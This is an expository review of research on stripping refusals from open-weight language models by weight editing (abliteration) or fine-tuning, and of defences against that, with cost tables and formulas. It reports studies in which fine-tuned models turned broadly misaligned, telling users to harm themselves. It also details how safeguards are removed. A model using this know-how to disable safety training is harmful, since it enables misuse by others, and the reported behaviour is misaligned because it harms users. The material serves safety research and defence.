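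k₁Δl₁ = k₂Δl₂

In the spring analogy, the amount of data from each stage of training corresponds to stiffness, and the change in how well the language model fits that data corresponds to stretch. If there was 1,000 times as much pretraining data as safety data, a small amount of further training should disturb the fit to the safety data about 1,000 times as much as the fit to the pretraining data. The derivation treats the language model as if it had learned from all the data at once, but real models learn in stages. It also relies on an assumption about how the data is distributed, which the researchers call the theory's main weakness.

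The first experiment tested whether models resist moving away from pretraining. It fine-tuned three Llama base models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, saving copies along the way, then trained earlier copies on later copies' replies and later copies on earlier copies' replies. Training later copies on earlier replies produced the lower loss in all 27 comparisons. That consistency is impressive, but on safety data the two Llama 2 models showed differences of only 0.3% to 5.4%. A lower loss can also mean that the earlier copies wrote more predictable text, which would be easier for any copy to imitate.

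In the second experiment, Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2B were trained on varying amounts of safe conversation, then on a small amount of unsafe conversation. Safety scores fell quickly and then levelled off. The two-option example behaves in much the same way because its steps weaken as the old behaviour becomes rare. This pattern alone is therefore not evidence of elasticity.

But the researchers also found that the models with the most safety training ended up less safe than those with the least. The two-option example can't produce this result, because a model that starts with a larger lead for refusal keeps the larger lead after any number of identical steps. Something else must have made the extra safety training fragile, and elasticity is one possible cause. The effect was stronger in larger Qwen models, up to 7 billion parameters, and in versions of the small model TinyLlama that were pretrained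 on more data.

All of this drift happened during further training, and it was towards pretraining, not towards safety training. Elasticity therefore helps to explain why fine-tuning without refusals works so easily on an aligned model. It also suggests that the new habit of answering is no more secure than the old habit of refusing, because the fine-tuning data, like the safety training data, is tiny compared with the pretraining data. If someone later trains the model for an unrelated purpose, the theory predicts that it will move towards its base model's behaviour. The base versions of models like Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5 refuse many harmful requests, so some refusals could return even if none of the effects of safety training did.

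Ji and colleagues did not test that sequence. They trained models to be safe and then unsafe, and scored how harmful the replies were instead of counting refusals. Testing the prediction would require training an aligned model on answers alone, then on something unrelated, and comparing any returning refusals with those of the base model and the original chat model.

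## What does fine-tuning cost, and how do the two approaches compare?

Fine-tuning trains the model to imitate the example replies as a whole, including their tone, mistakes and lack of refusals. Its side effects therefore depend on the data as well as the model.

### Refusals lost by accident

Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals even when nobody is trying to remove them. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) trained two chat models on public datasets of ordinary instructions and replies, then had GPT-4 judge their responses to harmful requests. After training on one dataset, the share of clearly harmful replies rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama 2 7B. The share also rose with the other datasets.

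Safety weakened most consistently for malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning, so someone who only wanted fewer refusals of medical questions could end up with a model that helps with fraud. Mixing examples of refusals into the training data restored only part of the lost safety. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate fell from 31.8% to about 20%, and 1,000 added examples worked no better than 250.

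Later work found the same weakness in models from 2024. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that training on school arithmetic substantially weakened safety in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, though less than training on harmful data did. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) argues that harmless fine-tuning disrupts a mechanism on the output side of the model that routes harmful requests to refusals. That would explain why refusals are easy to lose but possible to recover, and it fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that a model still recognizes harm after it stops refusing. EdgeRunner's military tuning is an exception, since it removed almost no refusals.

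### When the answers are bad

Fine-tuning can also change a model's behaviour far beyond refusal. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) describes how Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o only on insecure code and got harmful replies to questions unrelated to programming. The model told users to electrocute themselves and argued for eradicating humanity. Researchers call it emergent misalignment when training on a narrow task produces misaligned behaviour in unrelated areas.

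Training data can lack refusals without containing bad answers, so it matters which feature of the data causes misalignment. Betley and colleagues trained other models on secure code, and on insecure code that users had requested for teaching purposes. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) notes that neither group became broadly misaligned. In a larger version of this control, Domingues and colleagues took 12 of their 13 harmful datasets and trained a second copy of each model on the same prompts with good answers, and misalignment barely rose.

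Those controls show that training on ordinary good answers is fairly safe, but someone fine-tuning without refusals also wants the model to answer dangerous requests. The most relevant evidence comes from *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which tested a helpful-only version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse. OpenAI had filtered safety-related requests and refusals out of its post-training data, then rewarded it for answering every query. The model scored 7% on the study's measure of misalignment because it failed in a few narrow areas, for example by suggesting suicide to a vulnerable user, but it showed no general misalignment. When the researchers then trained it on incorrect answers, it became about as misaligned as safety-trained models given the same training.

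On this evidence, leaving out refusals does not make a model broadly malicious, while training it on bad answers can. The 7% is still a drawback, because a good reply to a user in danger may have to decline what the user asks for, and training a model to answer everything doesn't teach it to do that. The result also comes from a single model that OpenAI built without safety training, so it doesn't show what happens when someone trains an aligned model to answer dangerous requests.

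The helpful-only model is also relevant to a dispute about what causes broad misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) found that a model trained on insecure code assigned harmful text much the same probabilities as its base model did, and suggested that the training had eroded earlier alignment instead of teaching something new. If the lost alignment were only the training to refuse, the helpful-only model should have been broadly misaligned from the start, and it was not. The erosion explanation could still be right if the insecure code erodes the effects of the wider training that turns a base model into a considerate assistant, which the helpful-only model had received.

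*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) found that the effect is fairly predictable. The closer a test prompt was to the centre of the training data in the base model's representation, the more harmful the reply tended to be after training. The average rank correlation between distance and harm was −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. Someone who trains a model on doubtful answers about one subject should therefore expect the worst results on similar subjects, even if some harm appears on less similar ones.

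Models also differ greatly in how strongly they react. Domingues and colleagues trained eight open-weight models on each of the 13 harmful datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and hallucination (stating falsehoods as fact). They left out test questions on the subject of the training data and expressed each change as a share of the room left for the behaviour to get worse:

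Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r)

Here r is how often the model showed the behaviour before training, and r′ is how often it did afterwards. A rise from 0.6 to 0.8 gives Δ = 0.5, because it is half of the largest possible rise, 0.4. The average Δ was 0.565 for Ministral 3 14B, 0.306 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8 27B. Qwen's figure may be low partly because the training method left much of that model's unusual architecture untouched.

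Refusal rates barely moved in the same experiments, so counting refusals would have missed most of the change. Ministral's refusal rate fell by only 6.3 percentage points, and Gemma 3 4B refused slightly more often after training even though its average Δ was 0.217.

*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only two of 12 open-weight models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, and a correlation of 0.67 between size and severity. Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship with size, but their largest model had 70 billion parameters, so both results can be right. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* also reports that models usually learn the intended task before they become misaligned. In most cases, stopping training earlier avoided misalignment and kept over 90% of task performance.

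### Forgetting, imitation and false confidence

Fine-tuning can make a model forget facts or make it worse at using the facts it retains. Tests of ability mostly detect the first kind of loss. In Domingues and colleagues' experiments, six of the eight models stayed within 1.7 points of their original average on three such tests, while the other two lost 5.9 and 6.7 points. Yet the share of coherent replies fell in every model, including by 26.5 points in Qwen3 8B, whose test average rose by a point. The training data was deliberately bad, so better data should do less damage, but these results show that a model can keep its test scores and still write less coherently.

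Many of the harmful datasets contain incorrect answers in one field, and training on them also increased hallucination outside that field, with an average Δ of 0.730 in Ministral and 0.406 in Llama 3.3 70B. Some of this increase may be lost knowledge rather than a new tendency to make things up, since comparing a reply with the correct answer doesn't distinguish the two. Either way, a model trained on answers from an unreliable source may make mistakes beyond the ones in its training data.

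A subtler problem is that training data with an answer to every question contains no examples of the model admitting that it doesn't know. A filter that looks for phrases like "I can't" or "I'm unable" will delete admissions of ignorance along with refusals. In their military study, FitzGerald and colleagues needed a second model to tell the two apart.

One of their question sets happens to test for false confidence, because many of its 1,047 questions, all written by a language model, have no answer. For example, one is about the weaknesses of an aircraft carrier's electronic defences but never names the carrier. Llama 4 Scout's responses stated that it lacked the information for 12.1% of the set, compared with 0.0% for an edited version of EdgeRunner's 20-billion-parameter model and 2.2% for EdgeRunner Medium, a fine-tuned version of Mistral Small 3.2. The edited model answered 76.0% of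 the questions, and EdgeRunner Medium answered 67.5%.

It would be wrong to blame the edit or the fine-tuning for this. Before the edit, the EdgeRunner model admitted ignorance only 0.1% of the time because it refused 95.3% of the questions on safety grounds, which hid how it would handle a question with no answer. The study doesn't report a figure for Mistral Small 3.2 before fine-tuning or count how many of the new answers were invented. In principle, fine-tuning on data that includes appropriate admissions of ignorance could correct the problem, but a formula that only removes refusal cannot.

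### Both approaches on the same models

Most studies of editing and fine-tuning use different models and tests, which makes the two methods hard to compare. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, the main account of FAR.AI's work on the safety gap, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) tried both on Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models with 0.5 to 405 billion parameters. The edit removed one averaged direction. They fine-tuned on a small set of conversations in which an assistant agrees to harmful requests and, separately, on conversations with only safe replies.

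They measured compliance by having an automatic judge assess replies to 1,111 dangerous questions about biology, chemistry and computer security. To measure knowledge, they used nearly 4,000 multiple-choice questions on related but harmless material, and read the model's answer from its probabilities so that refusals couldn't lower the score. To measure quality, they had another model rate answers to 100 trivia questions. The table gives compliance on the biology questions and the quality of the trivia answers, both in per cent. "Tuned" means trained on the harmful conversations.

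| Model | Compliance: original | Edited | Tuned | Quality: original | Edited | Tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2 | 67 | 58 | 80 | 81 | 58 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 3 | 85 | 70 | 89 | 87 | 74 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0 | 98 | 73 | 93 | 92 | 70 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18 | 99 | 78 | 97 | 98 | 84 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3 | none | 80 | 97 | none | 92 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 75 | 92 | 79 | 87 | 82 | 69 |
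| Qwen 2.5 7B | 43 | 99 | 98 | 93 | 93 | 88 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 20 | 100 | 95 | 95 | 94 | 88 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 21 | 98 | 92 | 97 | 97 | 89 |

In all eight models that received both treatments, the edited version complied more often and wrote better trivia answers than the fine-tuned one. Editing lowered quality by about 1 point on average, and fine-tuning lowered it by about 14. Accuracy on the biology knowledge questions never changed by more than two points, so neither treatment erased the models' knowledge. Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that editing may be the more targeted and less invasive approach.

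The comparison is not entirely fair to fine-tuning. The researchers chose each edit partly for how little it changed replies to harmless prompts, but they fine-tuned on harmful conversations without a similar safeguard. A small set of these conversations teaches a narrow style along with compliance, and a model that copies this style will answer trivia badly even if it knows the answers. A large, varied and well-written dataset might harm quality much less. The quality test also favored the edits because it used short factual questions. Most of the known damage from editing appears on loaded questions like those in TruthfulQA, and the study didn't include any.

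Editing also failed at both ends of the size range. The researchers found no suitable direction in the smallest Qwen model, which already complied with 74% of the biology questions and so had little refusal to remove. They also couldn't produce a good edited version of Llama 3.1 405B, partly because of hardware limits. Fine-tuning worked on the 405B model and lowered quality by only 5 points. In the Llama family, the quality loss from fine-tuning was generally smaller in larger models.

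Dombrowski and colleagues also fine-tuned models on safe conversations, many of which contain explicit refusals of harmful requests. Even so, training on the larger safe set raised Llama 3.1 8B's compliance with the biology questions from 0% to 86% and Qwen 2.5 72B's from 21% to 94%. Fine-tuning can evidently damage refusal even when the data includes examples of it. This set also reduced accuracy on the computer-security knowledge questions by 8 points in Qwen 2.5 32B and 9 in the 72B version, while no weight edit lowered accuracy in any of the three subjects by more than 2 points. When refusals disappear after fine-tuning, the cause may therefore be general disruption to the model rather than learning to answer from the examples.

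To estimate danger, Dombrowski and colleagues multiplied compliance by accuracy on the knowledge questions. For the tuned Llama models, the product on biology rises from 0.33 at 1 billion parameters to 0.68 at 405 billion. They acknowledge that this figure will be too high if a model uses its knowledge less well in answering a dangerous question than in picking an option on a harmless exam. Even the best comparison of the two approaches therefore measures competence only indirectly.

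### The price of the last refusals

FitzGerald and colleagues measured how one model's performance changes as edits remove more of its refusals. They started from EdgeRunner 20B, the military version of gpt-oss-20b that still refused nearly all of the veterans' 221 questions. An automatic search produced many edits of different strengths, and the researchers tested 24 of the edited models on ten sets of military tasks and seven general exams. The table shows some of the results. Losses are relative, so a fall from 50% to 49% counts as a 2% loss.

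| Veterans' questions answered (%) | Average change on military tasks (%) | Average change on general exams (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 (before editing) | – | – |
| 69.5 | −2.0 | −2.3 |
| 79.6 | −4.8 | −3.0 |
| 88.2 | −7.1 | −3.8 |
| 93.1 | −14.3 | −5.6 |
| 82.7 (most aggressive edit) | −34.2 | −10.3 |

The first 66.5-percentage-point increase in the answer rate reduced military performance by 2.0%, or 0.03% per point. The next 23.6 points reduced it by a further 12.3%, or 0.52% per point, about 17 times as much. No edited model answered more than 93.1% of the questions, and the most aggressive edits produced lower answer rates while doing far more damage. For this model and method, performance fell little until removal was about two thirds complete, after which each further gain came with a steadily larger loss.

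The effects varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. The edit that answered 79.6% of the questions did not change scores on one set of combat-medicine questions but lowered them by 16.2% on a set about the C-130 transport aircraft. TruthfulQA scores fell by up to 21.8%, while arithmetic scores did not change significantly at any edit strength and instruction-following generally improved. The researchers read cases where a heavily edited model failed and the original had succeeded, and found no pattern. The edited model's reasoning was as long as the original's but was wrong more often.

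They also tested a popular edited version of Gemma 3 12B. It answered 95.5% of the veterans' questions, up from 41.8%, but lost 12.3% on the general exams, with a 27.8% loss on a set of very hard science questions. Its drift on harmless prompts was 0.10, while the EdgeRunner edit that answered 93.1% had a drift of 1.22 but lost less than half as much on the general exams. This agrees with Young's finding that a small drift doesn't guarantee a small loss.

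FitzGerald and colleagues call editing a stopgap and consider losses of 10% to 30% unacceptable. They recommend complete post-training instead, perhaps with an extra stage before it. This would leave out only the safety data that interferes with a mission and keep other safety behaviour, such as protecting personal information. That is more precise than removing all refusals, but they haven't published a test of it. They also didn't compare editing with fine-tuning aimed at refusal, since the EdgeRunner model's military training had a different purpose. EdgeRunner Medium answered 63.7% of the veterans' questions without any editing, but we can't tell how much of that was due to fine-tuning without a score for the original Mistral model.

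### The two approaches side by side

In the table below, "measured" means at least one study tested the point directly, and "inferred" means the point follows from how the method works or from indirect evidence.

| | Weight editing | Fine-tuning on answers |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Measured: 67% to 100% compliance on biology questions in eight models (Dombrowski and colleagues), and at most 93% of questions answered in EdgeRunner 20B (FitzGerald and colleagues) | Measured: 58% to 98% in the same eight models. Hermes 4 still refuses often |
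| Loss of ability | Measured: about 1 point of trivia quality, but 2% to 34% on military tasks as refusals fall | Measured for small, narrow datasets: about 14 points of trivia quality. Unknown for large, well-made ones in a matched comparison |
| Off-target effects | Measured: lower TruthfulQA scores, and more optimistic bets on share prices (Fafuła) | Measured: broad misalignment from bad answers, but only narrow failures in one model trained without refusals |
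| Control over what replaces a refusal | Inferred: very little, because the model falls back on whatever it would otherwise have said | Inferred: considerable, because the data supplies the new replies, though they may not generalise as intended |
| Dependence on data | Measured: needs prompts but no answers, and can fail if the prompts cover too few kinds of refusal | Measured: strong, since good and bad answers to the same prompts produce very different models |
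| Survival of the old behaviour | Inferred for recognition of harm, from the warnings in edited models' replies. Unknown for spare refusal mechanisms | Measured for recognition of harm. Unknown for refusals learned in safety training |
| Visibility to a third party | Inferred: someone with both files can recognise a simple edit, but not its effects on behaviour | Inferred: someone with both files can see that the weights changed, but needs the data to learn what the training taught |

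The control row is the best argument for fine-tuning. Perplexity wanted R1 1776 to give a different account of certain subjects, and an edit that only cancels refusal could not have produced one. The completeness and ability rows favour editing, but only for users who will accept some remaining refusals.

The two columns are less distinct than they look. Removing a direction r of length 1 from a weight matrix W gives

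W′ = W − r(rᵀW)

The subtracted term has rank one, because everything it produces lies along r. A common, cheap form of fine-tuning leaves W as it is and trains a small addition to it. In the smallest version, the result is

W′ = W + baᵀ

where a and b are vectors that training adjusts. If training happened to arrive at b = −r and a = Wᵀr, it would produce exactly the same weights as the edit. So the simplest edit is one of the changes that fine-tuning could have found, and the methods differ in how they search. The small size of such a change is no protection either, since Domingues and colleagues cite work in which a single rank-one addition was enough to cause emergent misalignment.

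Optimisation-based edits are even closer to fine-tuning. They adjust the weights to improve a chosen measure, such as fewer refusals with little drift, much as fine-tuning adjusts them to make the example replies more likely. Wollschläger and colleagues trained a direction so that removing it would make a model answer harmful requests, which is close to fine-tuning with a very tight limit on what can change. The results of such a search also depend partly on chance. When Young repeated ten of his edits with a different random starting point, the share of held-out requests that a model still refused varied with a standard deviation of 9.2 percentage points. He estimates that two separately optimised edits must differ by more than 25.9 points before the difference clearly exceeds this noise.

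Some altered models combine the two approaches. The EdgeRunner model went through military fine-tuning and then an edit, but people can also fine-tune someone else's published edited model. FitzGerald and colleagues could isolate the effect of their edit because they had the fine-tuned model from just before it. Someone who downloads a combined model without that intermediate version can compare it only with the original, and so can't tell which step caused a given fault.

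## Can refusal be made inseparable from ability, and what follows for publishing weights?

A developer can try to build a model whose refusals can't be cleanly removed. If the developer could tie refusal to the model's abilities, anyone who removed the refusals would be left with a useless model. The developer could then publish the weights and still have some say over how people use them.

An attempt to remove refusal can fail because the editor never finds what produces it, or because removing it ruins the model. Refusal is inseparable from ability only in the second case. In the first, the model is safe only until a better search finds what produces the refusals. Most tests of defences count the refusals that survive an edit, which doesn't distinguish the two cases, so it also matters how much ability the model loses.

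### Longer refusals

Most safety-trained models refuse in a sentence or two of stock phrases. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) suspected that this uniform wording concentrates refusal in one direction, so they taught three small models to refuse at length. Each new response contained a neutral overview of the topic, then an explicit refusal, then a brief explanation of the ethical reasons. GPT-4o wrote 4,289 such responses, and the researchers mixed them with 5,711 ordinary instructions and answers to keep the models useful.

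They then attacked each of their retrained models. They computed new candidate directions for each model, tried removing each one, and kept the edit that eliminated the most refusals while leaving more than 70% of replies coherent. The table gives the percentage of 550 harmful requests that each edited model refused, and how much the edit changed its score on MMLU, the test of general knowledge.

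| Model | Refusals after the edit: original | Refusals after the edit: retrained | MMLU change: original | MMLU change: retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 20.7 | 92.7 | −0.7 | −4.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 15.1 | 90.9 | −1.6 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 13.6 | 96.7 | −1.3 | −5.2 |

The retraining lowered MMLU scores by only 0.6 to 1.3 points. In Llama and the smallest Qwen model, the edit then did several times as much damage to the retrained version as to the original, as a developer trying to make refusal inseparable from ability would hope. The retrained Qwen 3B model kept both its refusals and its ability after the edit. This seems to be because the edit failed to target refusal correctly in that model, and a better edit might succeed.

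The refusal figures may be too high, because the automatic judge only checked whether a reply was safe. These models learned to begin with a harmless overview, so an edited model that gave only the overview would be counted as refusing. An incoherent reply could be counted the same way, and 10.9% of the edited Llama model's replies were incoherent.

Abu Shairah and colleagues attribute the result to the distance between a model's average activations for harmful and harmless prompts, which the edit shrank less in the retrained models. Their figures for Llama 2 fit this explanation poorly. After the edit, the distance was 83.3 in the original model, which refused about a fifth of the requests, but only 61.0 in the retrained one, which refused over nine tenths. A model's activations for harmful and harmless requests can evidently be well separated even when it answers both, as Zhao and colleagues'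 results suggest.

The timing of the refusal may matter more. A standard refusal comes in the first few tokens of a reply, so the activations just before the reply strongly indicate whether the model will refuse. A retrained model begins with an informative paragraph whether or not the request is harmful, and declines harmful requests only afterwards. A direction computed from activations at the end of the prompt might then capture less of what produces the refusal. If so, the defence works partly because the usual calculation misses some of what it is meant to find.

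### Safety from the start of training

Developers can also begin teaching safety in pretraining. In *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025) tested versions of the 1.7-billion-parameter SmolLM2 that another group had trained this way. One version learned from unfiltered text and another only from text that classifiers rated safe. A third also learned from unsafe passages that the developers rewrote as educational or cautionary accounts. Other versions added example refusals, tags marking harmful text, or both.

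The researchers tested each model on 50 harmful and 50 harmless prompts, before and after removing a direction from its activations. The version with every ingredient kept most of its refusals and changed the least. The version with only safe and rewritten text refused more harmful prompts than any other before the edit, but lost many of those refusals afterwards. Adding either tags or example refusals to the rewritten text reduced this loss. A high refusal rate before the edit therefore does not reliably predict how well a model's refusals will survive it.

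Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that a mixture of safety signals spreads through the model and is harder to erase than a single one. Their results only weakly support that conclusion. With 50 prompts, a refusal rate near 80% has a margin of error of about 11 points. The researchers also describe training on refusals alone as fragile, although they list no version that had refusals as its only safety ingredient.

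A bigger problem is that, as they describe the edit, they subtracted each group's own average from its activations before looking for the main axis of variation. This removes the difference between the two averages, which Arditi and colleagues used as the refusal direction. The edit still reduced refusals in several models, but a model that withstood it might not withstand a better-aimed one. The study also didn't measure ability after the edit, so it can show that some refusals survived, but not that removing them would have reduced ability.

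### Hiding the signal

Another strategy is to interfere with the calculation of the refusal direction. The method in Truong (2026), in *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases*, changes the weight matrices that write to the residual stream. In its simplest form, a matrix W becomes

W′ = W + (a − r)(rᵀW)

where r is the refusal direction and a is a random vector, which Truong calls an alias. Multiplying out the brackets gives

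W′ = [W − r(rᵀW)] + a(rᵀW)

The part in square brackets is the matrix that abliteration would produce. The last term puts the missing signal back, but along a instead of r. Later layers read the signal along r, so Truong also adjusts the matrices that read from the residual stream, to make them respond to the altered stream much as they did to the original. If different layers use different aliases, no single direction contains the whole signal.

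Truong measured refusal with a score, not a percentage, that rises as a model refuses more. Without the defence, an edit lowered the score of Llama 3 8B from 10.0 to 5.7. With the defence, a new edit computed on the protected model lowered it from 10.2 to 7.8. Gemma 2 9B's score fell from 7.1 to −16.0 without the defence and from 7.2 to −1.3 with it. The defence therefore prevented about 45% of the drop in Llama and 63% in Gemma, but both models still refused much less after the edit.

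The defence lowered Llama's score on grade-school arithmetic by 1.4 points, but it lowered Gemma's from 56.2% to 33.6% before anyone had attacked the model. Truong attributes this to the larger change in Gemma, which replaced four directions in each matrix instead of one. A defence like that gives every honest user a less capable model in order to protect against a few others. In *LLM Abliteration Prevention Via Refusal Aliases*, a shorter account of the same work, Truong calls the gain on Gemma the largest of any defence tested. But in the full paper, a defence called AlphaSteer left Gemma with a higher refusal score after the edit, though it reduced arithmetic scores even more.

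Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, use further training to hide the signal. Their method reduces the quantity

d = (m₁ − m₂)² / (v₁ + v₂)

Here m₁ and m₂ are the average readings along the refusal direction for harmful and harmless prompts, and v₁ and v₂ are their variances. For example, if the averages are 6 and 0 and both variances are 1, then d is 18 and the groups barely overlap. If training brings the first average down to 1, d falls to 0.5 and the groups overlap heavily, so their difference is much less useful to an editor. Because the formula divides by the variances, merely shrinking all the activations doesn't reduce d. Other parts of the training preserve the model's refusals and its answers to harmless prompts, so the refusals must come to depend on something outside that direction.

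INSEP, named for inseparability, makes harmful and harmless activations hard to separate along one direction. It doesn't try to tie refusal to ability. Its developers say it is meant to degrade the editor's estimate, and they acknowledge that it makes an attack harder but not impossible.

They also compared seven defences, including refusal aliases, on eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. They attacked each protected model with four kinds of weight edit and one method that alters no weights, then calculated an overall score:

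score = (1 − harm) × q × k

Harm is the average harmfulness of the replies to dangerous requests. The factor q is the lowest of three shares: replies that are coherent, replies that answer the question, and harmless requests that the model doesn't refuse. The factor k is the share of the original MMLU score that the model keeps. The table shows results for Qwen 2.5 7B.

| | Undefended | INSEP | Refusal aliases |
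|---|---|---|---|
| Average harm after the four weight edits | 0.61 | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Share of coherent replies | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.54 |
| Share of replies that answer the question | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| Overall score | 0.47 | 0.86 | 0.42 |

Refusal aliases did better on harm alone, but about half of the protected model's replies were incoherent, and incoherent replies do little harm. When asked how to make a realistic document for a prank, one model with aliases produced a heading, a document number and a garbled repetition of the heading. Aliases scored lower than no defence on four of the seven models with results. The comparison may be unfair to Truong because it used default settings, whereas Truong's study chose settings separately for each model. The comparison's scores on Qwen also varied widely between training runs.

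INSEP had the highest score on all eight models, averaging 0.80 against 0.47 for no defence. Brugere and colleagues invented INSEP, so an independent test would be more persuasive. One of the five attacks was also of a kind that only INSEP's training covered. The directions used in the edits came from prompts that largely overlapped with INSEP's training data. The researchers did not test fine-tuning, or an editor who trains a new direction on the protected model. The second omission matters because Wollschläger and colleagues' trained directions worked so well.

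The comparison also casts doubt on an earlier result. Agnihotri and colleagues had also tried their edit on Qwen3 14B, which lost no refusals, but here, without a defence, that model had the second-lowest overall score of the eight. It probably seemed resistant in the earlier test because the edit was weak. The same could be true of any model tested against only one kind of edit, including the best SmolLM2 version.

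Truong points out that a developer has to apply aliases before first releasing the weights, because anyone with an unprotected copy can edit that instead. The same is true of the other methods, so none of them can protect a model that is already public.

### Training against later tampering

Longer refusals, aliases and INSEP were all designed with weight editing in mind. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to protect models against fine-tuning, which many people had considered very hard or even impossible. Their method first adds an ordinary safeguard, such as training the model to refuse. It then repeats a cycle many times. A simulated attacker fine-tunes the model, the training procedure measures how much of the safeguard is left, and it adjusts the weights from before the attack so that the next attack will leave more.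 In symbols, training looks for weights θ that minimise

λ₁ E[L₁(attack(θ))] + λ₂ L₂(θ)

L₁ is low when the safeguard still works after an attack, and E averages L₁ over many simulated attacks. L₂ is low when the unattacked model still performs well on ordinary text, and the two λs set how much each term counts. Without L₂, the best solution might be to fill the model with noise, which would prevent misuse by making the model useless.

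The choice of L₁ made a large difference. One version, meant to stop a model from relearning dangerous knowledge, trained the model to maximise the simulated attacker's loss. Attacks then stalled for the first few steps but soon recovered. Another version rewarded uncertain predictions after an attack, and with enough training, attacks made little progress at any point. A defence like the first would do well in a short test but fail in a longer one.

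Tamirisa and colleagues tested their models against up to 26 attacks, including many not used in training. They report that the safeguards survived hundreds of steps of fine-tuning and that the models kept their general abilities. This was an advance on earlier safeguards, which had failed after a handful of steps. However, they assumed an attacker with a limited budget, such as 500 steps, and considered only fine-tuning. *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLM Defenses Without Fine-tuning*, from 2026, reports that defences built to survive fine-tuning are still vulnerable to simpler changes.

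This weakness is common in defences of this type. Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, note that models trained against simulated attackers often fail against attacks that weren't in the training, even ones that differ only slightly in their settings. The developer also has only one chance to build in the defence, before releasing the weights, while attackers can keep trying for years with methods unknown at release. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so tamper resistance can only make harmful changes more difficult.

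Making refusal harder to remove could still be worthwhile. Many people choose abliteration because it is easy, and some of them would give up if removing refusal took weeks of work and a large dataset. A determined group would keep going, and it would only have to succeed once, because it could then share the altered file with everyone else.

If refusal were inseparable from ability, nobody could correct a model that refused too much. A hospital whose model would not discuss opioids in palliative care would have to accept that or find another model. Even the developer might be unable to fix its own mistakes, unless it kept a version from before the defence was applied. Inseparability would therefore be most useful for refusals that almost everyone agrees on, and would cause problems for the rest.

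### Leaving the knowledge out

All of these methods try to protect refusal. A developer can instead leave dangerous material out of the pretraining data, so that the model has less to reveal if someone removes its refusals. FAR.AI estimates a model's danger by multiplying its compliance by its knowledge. Filtering the data lowers the model's knowledge, while defences of refusal try to keep its compliance low.

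The best-known demonstration is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien and colleagues, 2025), which filtered text related to biological threats out of the pretraining data. This significantly reduced the models' knowledge of those topics. The multi-stage filter used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model, though it also removed many harmless documents. Casper and colleagues describe the study as one of a group in which filtering out whole areas of science produced more durable safeguards than post-training usually does. O'Brien is an author of both papers, so their assessment is not independent.

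Filtering is likely to last longer than refusal. Fine-tuning away refusals only brings out what the model can already do, so a small dataset is often enough. To restore missing knowledge, someone has to find it, collect it and teach it to the model, and a person with the expertise to do that has less need of the model.

Leaving knowledge out of a model is also easier than removing it later. Siddiqui and colleagues distinguish removing a capability from suppressing it, which leaves it in the model but normally hidden. They classify training on refusals and preferences as suppression. Unlearning aims to remove knowledge from a trained model, but often leaves traces from which the knowledge can return. Orgad and colleagues likewise failed to remove factual knowledge from a model without wider damage.

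Filtering doesn't always work, though. Casper and colleagues cite a study in which filtering had little effect on gpt-oss, and they suspect that results depend on implementation details. Developers often don't say how much data they filtered, so it is hard to tell why only some attempts succeed. It is also unclear whether larger models, which can learn more from each example, need stricter filters.

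How well filtering works also depends on the kind of harm. According to the same review, filtering training data has not produced durable safeguards against simple tendencies, such as toxic language or compliance with harmful requests, or for some very narrow scientific topics. The SmolLM2 version that learned only from safe text fits this pattern, since it lost refusals after the edit much as the unfiltered version did. Filtering also does little to prevent misuse that requires no special knowledge, such as writing a fraudulent bank letter, because a model that can write a polite letter from a bank already has the necessary skills.

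In other fields, the dangerous knowledge and the useful knowledge are the same. A model trained without any text about exploits would have been no use to the students in Campbell and colleagues' study. Parts of biology have a similar problem, because vaccine research requires knowledge of pathogens. Refusal at least lets a developer try to distinguish harmful from legitimate uses by context, whereas filtering the training data withholds the knowledge from everyone.

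Siddiqui and colleagues raise two further objections. A filter has to catch almost every document that contributes to a capability, but researchers don't yet know how to trace a capability to particular documents. The model may also work out some of what is missing from harmless text. If a developer discovers after training that the model still has the capability, the remedy is to filter again and retrain, which is very expensive for a large model. Even a perfect filter controls only what the model learned, so a user can still paste the missing text into a prompt and ask for help with it.

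### Altered models in circulation

The spread of altered models is hard to measure because nobody keeps a register of them. For *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, Sokhansanj (2025) searched Hugging Face for words such as "uncensored" and "unfiltered" in names, tags and descriptions. After excluding other kinds of software, he found 8,608 language model repositories.

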